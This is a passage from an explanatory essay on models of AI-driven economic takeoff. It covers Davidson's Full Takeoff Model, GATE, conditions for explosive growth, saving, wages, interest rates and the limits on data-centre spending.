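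The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes two further arguments. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that β is above 0, but an explosion depends on whether β is above λ. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He points out that in mathematics, AI went from failing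 at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. The comparison is strongest for research that AI can test with little compute. A computer can check a proof without training a large model, but testing some ideas in AI research may require training one.

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, r could still be below 1. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.25, so r is 0.8. If AI doubles effective research labour once and then stops improving, progress immediately becomes twice as fast. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace drifts back towards its old rate as software approaches 1.7 times the level it would otherwise have reached. If AI instead keeps taking over more of the work, the pace can keep rising for years with the same r. To distinguish these cases from a self-sustaining explosion, researchers would have to measure how much of each speed-up remains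 once automation, hiring and computing power stop growing.

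## Models in which hardware, software and output respond to AI

Most estimates for AI software hold computing power fixed to test whether software could take off by itself. But AI could also help design chips, and the extra output from AI could pay for more chips and research. Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves may be strong enough together. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connect these loops. In 2026, Davidson and colleagues derived a single condition for when the combined loops make growth explosive.

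### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Cotra's forecast used curves for hardware prices, spending and algorithms that depended only on the calendar. Davidson replaced them with equations in which people and AI systems produce the progress. Each simulated year runs as follows:

1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.
2. AI systems do those tasks in hardware research, in software research and in the production of goods and services. The computing power available to run them limits how much they do.
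3. Research raises the efficiency of software and the number of operations a dollar buys. Progress gets harder as each technology advances.
4. Output pays for more capital, more chips and a larger training run the next year.

Hardware, software and GDP therefore all respond to AI. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the equations, treats the size of the workforce and the general level of technology as unaffected by AI. The modeller also chooses the returns to research, how much the tasks still done by humans hold back the rest, and the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess for this gap is 10,000-fold.

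Investment is only partly endogenous. A richer economy has more to invest, and at some point people "wake up" to AI's economic potential and start spending more on it. But Davidson assumes how fast they increase their spending, so investors follow a schedule instead of comparing the cost of a data centre with the profit it might bring.

### How much the feedback adds

In the simplest version of Davidson's model, without help from AI, the effective compute of the largest training run grows fivefold a year at first. Part of this growth comes from giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. Once developers can't raise that share further, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year.

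The full model has more bottlenecks. Its takeoff lasts 12 years without AI feedback, which implies average growth of 2.2-fold a year, and five years with feedback, which implies 6.3-fold.

The size of the gap, which nobody has measured, can matter even more than whether hardware and software respond to AI. Davidson considered anything from a 10-fold to a 100-million-fold gap plausible, and had only weak evidence for choosing a value in that range. At the simple version's average pace of about threefold growth a year, the smallest of these gaps would take 2 years to cross and the largest 16.

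To account for this uncertainty, Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

This median is shorter than the best guess of five years for two reasons. If human-level AI is easy to train, the gap must be small, because it can't exceed the distance between today's largest training run and human-level AI. Excluding combinations that break this limit lowers the median gap to about 2,000-fold and the takeoff to about four years. In some runs of the model, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, which shortens the median by another year. The version in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

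The simulations leave out delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen takeoff. They also model capabilities as improving smoothly, which excludes sudden breakthroughs that would shorten takeoff. Davidson used his judgement to adjust for these omissions. The median stayed at about three years, but the range widened, with a 10% chance that takeoff takes less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20.

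Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would raise research effort more than tenfold. With a parallelization penalty of 0.5, ten times as much effort would make progress only about three times as fast.

### GATE and investors who plan ahead

*GATE* replaces Davidson's investment schedule with the choices of an imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over their whole future, counting consumption a year from now about 5% less than consumption today. The model therefore calculates the saving rate instead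 of taking it as an input.

The hardware trend becomes a result too. If H is the number of operations a dollar buys and I is yearly spending on hardware research, then

growth rate of H = θ × I^λ × H^(−β) × Λ

Here θ is a constant, and Λ is a factor that slows improvement more as chips approach a physical limit. By default λ is 0.14, β is 0.077 and hardware starts by improving 27.5% a year. Because λ is low, raising research spending tenfold raises this rate only to 38% a year. Epoch AI chose a low value because researchers duplicate each other's work and part of any extra spending goes to higher prices for research. In the long run, 1% more researchers brings 5.2% more operations per dollar, but 1% more research spending brings only 1.8%.

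The default ceiling on hardware is 100,000 times today's operations per dollar. Λ starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 with each tenfold improvement. Once hardware is 1,000 times better, Λ is 0.4, so the same research produces 40% of the growth it would without the ceiling.

The planner can also buy more chips of the existing kind, but buying them quickly is expensive. Suppose new chips bought in a year equal a fraction x of the existing stock. With the default settings, their average cost rises above the normal price by a factor of

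((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

- If new chips equal half the existing stock, they cost 3.75 times the normal price.
- If they equal the whole stock, they cost 10 times the normal price.
- If they equal twice the stock, they cost 39 times the normal price.

About 30% of the chip stock also wears out each year. Software progress raises effective compute sooner than hardware progress does, because better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only with new purchases.

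### What GATE still holds constant

*GATE* leaves out new human tasks and technological progress outside AI. It also holds constant the growth rate of the human workforce, at 0.25% a year by default, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at about 0.6. Users choose whether people can move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones or can't move at all.

AI also has no direct role in research in the model. Progress in chips and software depends on how much people spend, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer or by giving the planner a reason to invest more. The model leaves out the loop in which better software immediately supplies more AI researchers. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model can produce a rapid explosion in software only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

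In *GATE*, Epoch AI held general technology constant partly because letting AI improve it would lead to hyperbolic growth under many parameter settings. Future consumption would then have no upper limit, and the planner could no longer easily compare investment plans. A model can therefore hold a quantity constant to make its equations easier to solve, even if its authors expect the quantity to change. *GATE* says that leaving out AI's effect on general technology may make its growth estimates too low.

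### GATE's results

In the first published runs of *GATE*, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the actual level when the runs were published. Even with modest returns to research, the economy could buy enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. While automation was under way, world output grew by roughly 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%.

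Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the model could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive", required automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

Partial automation has such a large effect in the model because of the production equation. Suppose AI labour becomes unlimited on 30% of tasks and people move to the other 70%. With the default settings, output rises by 80% even if the economy has no more machines than before. That is growth of about 22% a year if the change takes three years, but only about 3% a year if it takes 20. Growth in the model therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks, as well as on how many it takes over.

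The default run has output growing by 23% a year in 2027. Potlogea and Ho considered this extremely unlikely and tested three changes that could slow it down:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- People whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

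With all three frictions in place, growth at 40% automation was 12% a year, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation. The acceleration therefore looks robust to these frictions, but all three tests still assume that any task can be automated with enough effective compute. They also leave out the robots that AI would need for physical work.

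### When endogenous investment misses the data

In these runs, Potlogea and Ho put the planner's optimal spending on AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. The model's starting value for actual investment in computing is $200 billion a year, less than a hundredth as much.

The planner spends this much because full automation is so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would eventually do all of their work. A large investment that brings full automation forward by even a year or two can be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Rising chip costs slow the planner down but don't outweigh a gain of this size.

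Potlogea and Ho treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Companies can't capture all the benefits of their research, and investors may be too cautious. But reducing the benefits that companies capture in the model barely changed initial investment, and adding uncertainty about automation lowered it only to about 15% of world output. They could not identify the main cause of the remaining difference between modeled and actual investment, and they accept that investors may see something important that the model leaves out.

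The second explanation seems at least as likely. The model's figure for current investment is off by a factor of a hundred, so there is little reason to trust its investment path for the next few years. Simply extrapolating recent spending would have predicted 2025 much better. Making a quantity endogenous improves a forecast only if the equation for it is roughly right. The model may still be correct that the incentive to invest grows as automation approaches.

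In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub also questions the model's constant elasticity between tasks. AI that now does routine work and makes experienced workers more valuable might later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between people and AI could change during the period the model covers. Golub thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold after such a change.

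The model also assumes that a planner decides how much to invest, whereas real companies compete. Golub points out that a market in which the winner takes almost everything could lead companies to invest more than a planner would, at least in the short run. Companies also ignore some of the harm that AI could do, so their research spending may be higher than is good for society.

Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions. It recommends using them to study broad dynamics, because the exact numbers are much less reliable.

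### Adding up the feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues ask whether the feedback loops together make growth accelerate without limit if AI does a fixed share of the work in each sector. This question is narrower than those the two larger simulations address. To answer it, they combine the returns to research in each technology with the share of work that AI does there.

A simplified version shows where the terms come from. Let c, s, h and y be the growth rates of effective compute, software efficiency, operations per dollar and output. If people spend a constant share of output on computing, then in the long run

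c = s + h + y

This is Davidson's formula from 2023, with spending now tied to output. AI performs a share f_S of software research and f_H of hardware research. If effective compute rises by 1%, research input in software rises by f_S percent, and software efficiency eventually rises by that amount times its returns to research, r_S. Hardware works the same way. Leaving out the growth that people contribute, this gives

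s = f_S r_S c

h = f_H r_H c

Output also rises with effective compute, both directly and through reinvestment. AI does a share f_Y of the labour that produces goods and services. Labour has a weight of 1 − α in production, where α is the weight of capital, so 1% more effective compute first raises output by (1 − α)f_Y percent. Part of the extra output goes into new machines, which raise output further. In the long run, this reinvestment brings the total gain to f_Y percent, which is the first gain divided by 1 − α.

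AI can also improve technology in the rest of the economy. If it does a share f_A of that research and the returns are r_A, technology improves by f_A r_A percent, and reinvestment again divides the gain by 1 − α. Therefore

y = f_Y c + f_A r_A c/(1 − α)

Adding the three growth rates shows how much further effective compute grows after an initial rise of 1%. If the further rise is more than 1%, each round of feedback is larger than the last. Growth is then explosive, which happens when

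f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1 − α) > 1

For software research alone, with AI doing all of it, the condition becomes r_S > 1, the same threshold as before. The new result is that several sectors can pass the threshold together even if none could alone.

### How little automation the condition requires

Davidson and colleagues set r_S to 1, r_H to 5, r_A to 0.32 and the labour share, 1 − α, to 0.6. If λ is 1, the hardware value matches the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips. Full automation would make the sum 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53, or 7.53. If AI does the same share of work in all four sectors, that share must exceed 1/7.53, or 13%.

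| Where AI does the work | Sum at full automation | Share of work needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | Above 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | Above 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | Above 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | Even 100% is not quite enough |

Hardware research accounts for two-thirds of the total. At these values, automating a fifth of it contributes as much to the condition as automating all software research. The thresholds are therefore sensitive to r_H. The uniform threshold would rise from 13% to 22% if r_H were 2, and to 28% if r_H were 1. r_H could plausibly be lower in the future, since the gains from shorter number formats are running out.

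The uncertainty about software matters much less for the uniform threshold, since raising r_S from 0.7 to 2.1 lowers that threshold only from 14% to 12%. But r_S still determines whether fully automating software research could cause an explosion with no automation elsewhere.

Automation below the threshold for an explosion also speeds up growth. In the simplified equations, people contribute a steady amount of growth and the feedback multiplies it. If the number of people in every sector grows at the same rate, 5% automation everywhere raises the long-run growth rate of effective compute by about half. At 10%, the rate is 3.6 times as high as without AI. A forecast that changes the hardware trend only after an explosion begins leaves out this acceleration.

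These shares measure how much AI contributes to research and production, not how often people use it. An engineer might use AI in every task even though it does very little of the work. The condition also assumes that scarce human tasks don't become a tighter bottleneck as AI labour grows. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

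### Why crossing the threshold does not give a date

An economy could be above the threshold and still have centuries to wait. Consider hardware research alone, with λ at 1, β at 0.2 and a starting growth rate of 30% a year, compounded continuously. Suppose spending and the number of human researchers stay constant, and AI initially contributes as much as the people it replaces. If AI does a share f of the work, the equation reaches infinity after 1/(0.3 × (f − 0.2)) years:

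- At 21%, it takes 333 years.
- At 30%, it takes 33 years.
- At 50%, it takes 11 years.
- At 100%, it takes about 4 years.

All four cases satisfy the condition, but in the first, physical limits would almost certainly matter long before the infinite point.

Davidson and colleagues therefore also simulate the full path of growth. In the table, the middle column applies their condition to each scenario.

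| Share of work done by AI | Sum in the condition | Years until the infinite point |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% in other sectors | 1.33 | 6 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 |

The scenario with 20% automation everywhere has the highest sum, but growth becomes infinite three years sooner when AI does all software research. A likely reason is that software responds to extra research faster than hardware does. The speed of this response depends on β and on how fast the technology is already improving.

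*GATE*, for example, starts with growth rates of 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. If λ is 1 for both, the r values of 5 for hardware and 1 for software imply β values of 0.2 and 1. After a small, lasting increase in the growth rate of research effort, hardware takes about 13 years to get halfway to its new growth rate, while software takes about one year.

In the software scenario, a small amount of automation elsewhere can also matter a lot. With r_S at 1, automating all software research brings the sum to exactly 1, which would speed up growth but not quite meet the condition for an explosion. Automating 5% of the other sectors as well would meet it by adding 0.33, mostly from hardware research.

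That result depends on two uncertain numbers. If r_S were 0.6, the sum would be 0.93 and the same amount of automation would not produce explosive growth. Raising the share in the other sectors to just over 6% would make growth explosive again. The exact shares are therefore less informative than the general finding that modest automation of hardware research and production can make up for weak returns in software.

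### Fixed automation and fixed saving

The simulations of Davidson and colleagues hold AI's share of the work constant after an initial step. In the scenario with 15% automation, AI does 15% of the work in every sector for 16 years, while effective compute grows enormously. Davidson's earlier model and GATE both let AI's share rise with effective compute, which is more realistic if larger training runs keep making AI more capable. A rising share would make the infinite point come earlier, and could push an economy that starts at 5% automation past the threshold.

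But a forecaster can't assume that AI already does 15% or 20% of the work in every sector. It may do most software research long before it does 5% of the work in chip factories, where many tasks are physical. The date then depends on how long AI takes to reach each share and on what happens afterwards. In Davidson's 2023 model, the 10,000-fold gap determines much of that time. *GATE* uses a gap of nearly a millionfold between the point where automation starts to rise and full automation, so the same transition takes far more effective compute.

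A fixed saving rate affects the timing differently. In the simplified equations, if people permanently double the share of output they spend on chips, they have more computing power at each level of output. The threshold stays at 13%, because a constant share adds nothing to long-run growth, whatever its level. But the extra computing power supplies more AI labour from the start, so growth accelerates sooner.

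If the share of output spent on computing keeps rising for several years, effective compute grows faster than output and efficiency alone would allow. A rise from 1% to 10% over five years adds a factor of 10, or about 58% a year. This boost has to end because spending on computing can't exceed the economy's whole output. It could still move the date at which a model reaches infinity if that date is only six or nine years away.

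The share could also fall just as AI research became more productive, if investors expected lower profits or governments restricted construction. A model with a fixed saving rate gives the same takeoff date whether investors are about to spend a quarter of world output on AI or cut their budgets.

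## Saving, investment, wages and interest rates after automation

Economists measured the saving rate, the labour share, population growth and the interest rate while people did most of the work. Automation would affect each differently.

### Kaldor's regularities and Lucas's critique

Kaldor's two regularities, steady growth in output per person and a steady labour share of income, have the same explanation. The stock of machines grows with the economy, but the number of workers grows much more slowly. As long as machines are poor substitutes for people, the scarcity of labour limits output, and inventions that make workers more productive earn the most. Trammell and Korinek put this kind of progress at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. It lets effective labour keep pace with the stock of machines, which keeps the labour share steady. If AI lets machines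 replace workers, labour no longer limits output, and companies have more reason to improve the machines instead.

The regularities are also less firm than their name suggests. Growth accelerated sharply with the Industrial Revolution, so Trammell and Korinek see steady growth as a recent anomaly. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, argue that digital technology has already broken Kaldor's pattern, with labour shares falling since the 1980s. Trammell and Korinek consider the rise in capital's share modest and think other causes easily explain it. On either view, the labour share has changed slowly enough that treating it as constant causes little error in a ten-year forecast without much automation.

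Relations of this kind can fail because people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy, as Lucas argued in 1976 about inflation and unemployment. For example, people spend more of a tax cut if they expect it to last, so a government that predicted the effect of a temporary cut from past permanent ones would overestimate it. Lucas's followers responded by modelling people's decisions directly, starting from what people want and what technology allows.

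The critique also applies well to the saving rate, because people decide how much to save based on interest rates and the income they expect. The saving rate could change years before AI automates much work, just because people expect the automation. Even depreciation is partly a choice, since companies replace chips sooner when new ones improve faster.

Lucas's followers built their models on foundations that policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and technology. This approach works less well for AI than for policy. A modeller studying a change in tax law can treat technology as fixed, but AI changes technology itself, including how easily machines replace people. Of these foundations, only preferences seem likely to stay roughly the same.

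Lucas's critique also doesn't show which way a relation will shift, and it applies equally to models that predict explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

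### Why saving becomes decisive

In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, the saving rate has no effect on long-run growth. If people save more, the economy builds more machines, but the same number of workers must operate them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. Wear and tear grows in proportion to the number of machines, so eventually the extra saving only pays for replacements. If capital has a weight of one third in production, doubling the saving rate eventually raises output per person by about 41%, and growth then returns to its old rate.

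If machines replace labour entirely, a new machine no longer needs a worker, and its contribution doesn't shrink. The economy then grows at the rate

s/v − δ

This is the earlier formula for machines that build machines, sA − d, in other symbols. The saving rate is still s and depreciation is now δ, while v, the value of the machines needed to produce one unit of output a year, replaces 1/A. With δ at 5%, growth is as follows:

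| Saving rate | v = 4 | v = 2 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | −2% | 1% | 7% |
| 24% | 1% | 7% | 19% |
| 48% | 7% | 19% | 43% |

At a saving rate of 24%, growth is 1% a year if v is 4 and 19% if v is 1. With v at 4, an economy that saves only 12% can't replace the machines that wear out.

Today's economy gives only a rough idea of v, the ratio of capital to yearly output. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, about 2.4 times yearly output of $29 trillion. But that stock consists of machines and buildings that people use, and excludes the machines that would replace those people, so v could be higher after automation. It could also fall as machines improve. If saving stayed at 24% while v started at 4 and fell by 10% a year, growth would rise from 1% to 12% after ten years and 44% after twenty.

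Erdil and Besiroglu approach the question through the cost of an AI worker. They assume that output depends on labour, with a weight of 0.7, and on other capital, with a weight of 0.3, and that technology and hardware prices stay fixed. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

If such a system needs 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, its estimated cost is about $15,000. A saving rate of 20%, ordinary for a Western country, is then enough. If AI systems and other capital wear out at about 30% a year, the required rate is about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

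The result is very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10^16 operations per second, the AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. If hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, the required saving rate would take about eight years to fall back to 20%. The calculation also leaves out the robots needed for physical work.

### Whether people would stop saving

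People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so a boom might seem to remove its own funding. Trammell and Korinek show that this probably can't stop superexponential growth. In the standard theory of saving, people plan for their consumption to grow at the rate

(return on saving − impatience) / η

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to someone who already has a lot. A high η means that people prefer an even standard of living and are reluctant to wait for a richer future.

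Suppose η is 4, impatience is 1% a year and machines do all the work. If the return on machines is a constant 10%, people want their consumption to grow by 2.25% a year, which requires saving 22.5% of their income (after replacing worn-out machines). If the return is 50%, they save 24.5%. A higher return makes people richer, so they can consume more now, but it also makes saving more worthwhile, and here the second effect is slightly stronger. If better technology keeps raising the return, planned consumption grows faster and faster, which is possible only if output does too. This conclusion fails if η rises quickly enough as people get richer that they eventually see almost no point in having more.

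Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly from wages save less than people who live mainly from capital, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to owners. In other models, retired people own most of the capital and want to spend it, so the same shift lowers saving.

There is little sign of either response yet. In the United States, the personal saving rate is close to its historic low, according to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Private investment has stayed at about the same share of GDP since 2018, though data centres have taken a larger part of it and housing a smaller part. A model with a fixed investment rate would therefore have got total investment about right through the AI boom so far, but missed the shift towards computing.

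### The labour share and wages

After full automation, labour's share of income can collapse even if nobody takes a pay cut. If workers initially receive 60% of income, total wages stay constant and output grows by 20% a year, wages will make up less than 10% of income after ten years.

Whether wages rise or fall is much less certain. Trammell and Korinek work through several cases, all of which assume that inventors turn to improving machines once machines can replace people:

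| After automation | Output growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Machines are perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Imperfect substitutes, limited natural resources | Faster but steady | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, limited natural resources | Faster but steady | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
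| Machines can build machines, but consumer goods still need people | Keeps accelerating | Can stay constant | Rise ever faster |

In the first case, people remain slightly better than machines at something, and an enormous supply of machines makes people's work at it very valuable. This advantage disappears if machines can do everything as well as people can.

Better robots can lower wages by drawing equipment away from human workers. If a truck or a laboratory brings in more money with a robot than with a person, its owner will give it to the robot, and the person will become less productive. When equipment has a weight of one third in this model, wages rise only if the technology that helps people improves more than half as fast as robots do. For example, if robots improve by 10% a year, that technology must improve by more than 5%.

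The last row of the table shows that growth could accelerate without limit while workers kept a constant share of income, so tracking the labour share might not reveal the acceleration. This result depends on a precise assumption about how consumer goods are made, which Trammell and Korinek regard as a special case.

"Labour share" can also mean the weight of labour in production, whether people or AI systems supply it. Davidson and colleagues use it in this sense when they set it at 0.6 in their condition for explosive growth. That weight could stay at 0.6 while AI systems took over the work and the share of income going to people fell towards zero.

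### Human population and AI workers

Human population growth is perhaps the safest of these parameters to treat as constant, because a baby boom takes about two decades to produce more workers, and a fast takeoff could be over by then. But growth models use population to measure how many minds are available for research, and AI could soon supply many more.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled every ten months for the last six years, growing about 130% a year, while the human workforce in *GATE* grows 0.25% a year.

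Population could still limit growth in the very long run. Suppose AI does all research but production still needs people. If r is about one third, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, automating research raises long-run technological growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growing by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Growth could be much faster for a while as computing power moved into research, and the research might lead to ways to automate production too.

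Population was endogenous for most of history. When people invented better ways to grow food, more children survived, and a larger population produced more inventions. Trammell and Korinek cite the economist Michael Kremer, who used this feedback loop to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them.

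### Interest rates

In the standard theory, an economic boom that people see coming raises interest rates before it arrives. People who expect to be rich want to borrow or spend now, so lenders can ask for more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the formula

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ, the inverse of η, measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. If σ were 2, the rate at 30% growth would be 16%. Fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save for a future they might not live to see.

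A rise in the interest rate from 2% to 31% would affect long-lived assets far more than short-lived ones. The yearly cost of owning an asset is roughly its price times the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate. For a chip that loses 30% of its value each year, this cost would rise from 32% to 61% of the price. For a building that loses 3%, it would rise from 5% to 34%, almost seven times as much. A model that kept interest at 2% would therefore overestimate investment in houses, power stations and other long-lived assets. Chip purchases might continue, because AI workers could earn enough to pay the higher rate.

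Chow and colleagues find support for their formula in data on inflation-protected bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was decades away or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

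There is a third possibility, because fast growth doesn't always raise interest rates. If new products keep extra money as useful as ever, or if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, they have no reason to save less. Risk matters too. When future consumption is uncertain, the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − variance/(2σ²)

because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. With growth of 11%, ρ at 1% and σ at 1, consumption would need a standard deviation of about 49% a year to bring the interest rate down to zero. No normal economy is that volatile as a whole, but a worker who might lose all wages to AI could face a comparable risk.

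The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite results about interest rates in two models. In the first (Maresca, 2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise early. In the second, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Companies that raise money by selling shares would therefore face a very high cost of capital, so a modeller who got the safe interest rate right could still overestimate investment.

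Market data don't settle whether AI raises or lowers interest rates. PIMCO, a large bond investor, reports in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that long-term bond yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models. Horwich reports that demand for data centres pushes rates up, though weaker housing investment has offset this so far, and that the fight against inflation also keeps rates high. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. If McKay is right, low long-term rates are weak evidence that AI will arrive late.

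### How long spending on computing can keep rising

Spending on computing has grown too fast for models to treat it as a constant share of output or total investment. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects more than $800 billion in 2026, which would be growth of about 42% a year since 2020. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

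The companies can no longer pay for this out of current earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' investments in 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* that Amazon's business brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter that ended in September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) estimates that borrowers issued $599 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 through late November. According to Moltzen, the Federal Reserve also counts over $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt on company balance sheets.

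Borrowing lets spending grow faster than profits for a while, but spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Assuming American output was $29 trillion in 2024 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation, the five companies' investments equal about 2.5% of it in 2026. If they grew by 42% a year, they would reach 10% in about 2031 and exceed total American output around 2039. This comparison is rough because some of the money is spent abroad, but a larger economy would delay the limit by only a few years.

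Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American build-out of data centres will need an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of the economy than the booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took. Analysts already expect growth in spending to slow. S&P Global Market Intelligence, as reported in 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), expects the five big cloud companies to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Starting from $800 billion in 2026, that total implies growth of about 19% a year, less than half the recent rate.

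Spending could keep growing quickly if AI raised output enough. The table starts from $800 billion of spending and $32 trillion of output. The first row continues the recent trend. In the other rows, spending's share of output stops rising at 10%, and output growth changes after five years.

| Assumption | Spending after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending always grows 42% a year | $4.6 trillion | $27 trillion | $154 trillion |
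| 10% limit, output keeps growing 5% a year | $4.1 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $6.7 trillion |
| 10% limit, output then grows 20% a year | $4.1 trillion | $10 trillion | $25 trillion |
| 10% limit, output then grows 50% a year | $4.1 trillion | $31 trillion | $236 trillion |

After ten years, the fixed trend overestimates spending fivefold if the economy grows normally, but slightly underestimates it if output grows by 50% a year. Assuming constant output growth of 5% instead would give the right figure in the first case but underestimate spending sixfold in the second.

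If spending does slow down, AI progress may slow with it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power for AI research and training also grew exponentially. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. Slower growth in computing power therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If computing power grows at half its previous rate in the model, the time horizon does too, and doubles every 14 months.

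The researchers tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in size. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows around 2028. With this slowdown, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that goal later and more of the progress towards it happens while computing power is growing slowly.

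These delays also depend on two constants, which bias the forecast in opposite directions. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing per dollar keeps improving at its old rate even as spending slows. But chip sales pay for much of the research behind this improvement, so slower spending could make the delays longer. They also assume that computing power alone limits research on algorithms, which rules out any acceleration from AI researchers. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace for reasons other than faster growth in training compute, which suggests that this assumption is already too strict and that the delays could be shorter.

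## Tasks that resist automation

More computing power speeds up only the tasks that AI can do. If people still have to do the rest, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task, which takeoff models usually hold constant.

### When one task becomes 100 times cheaper

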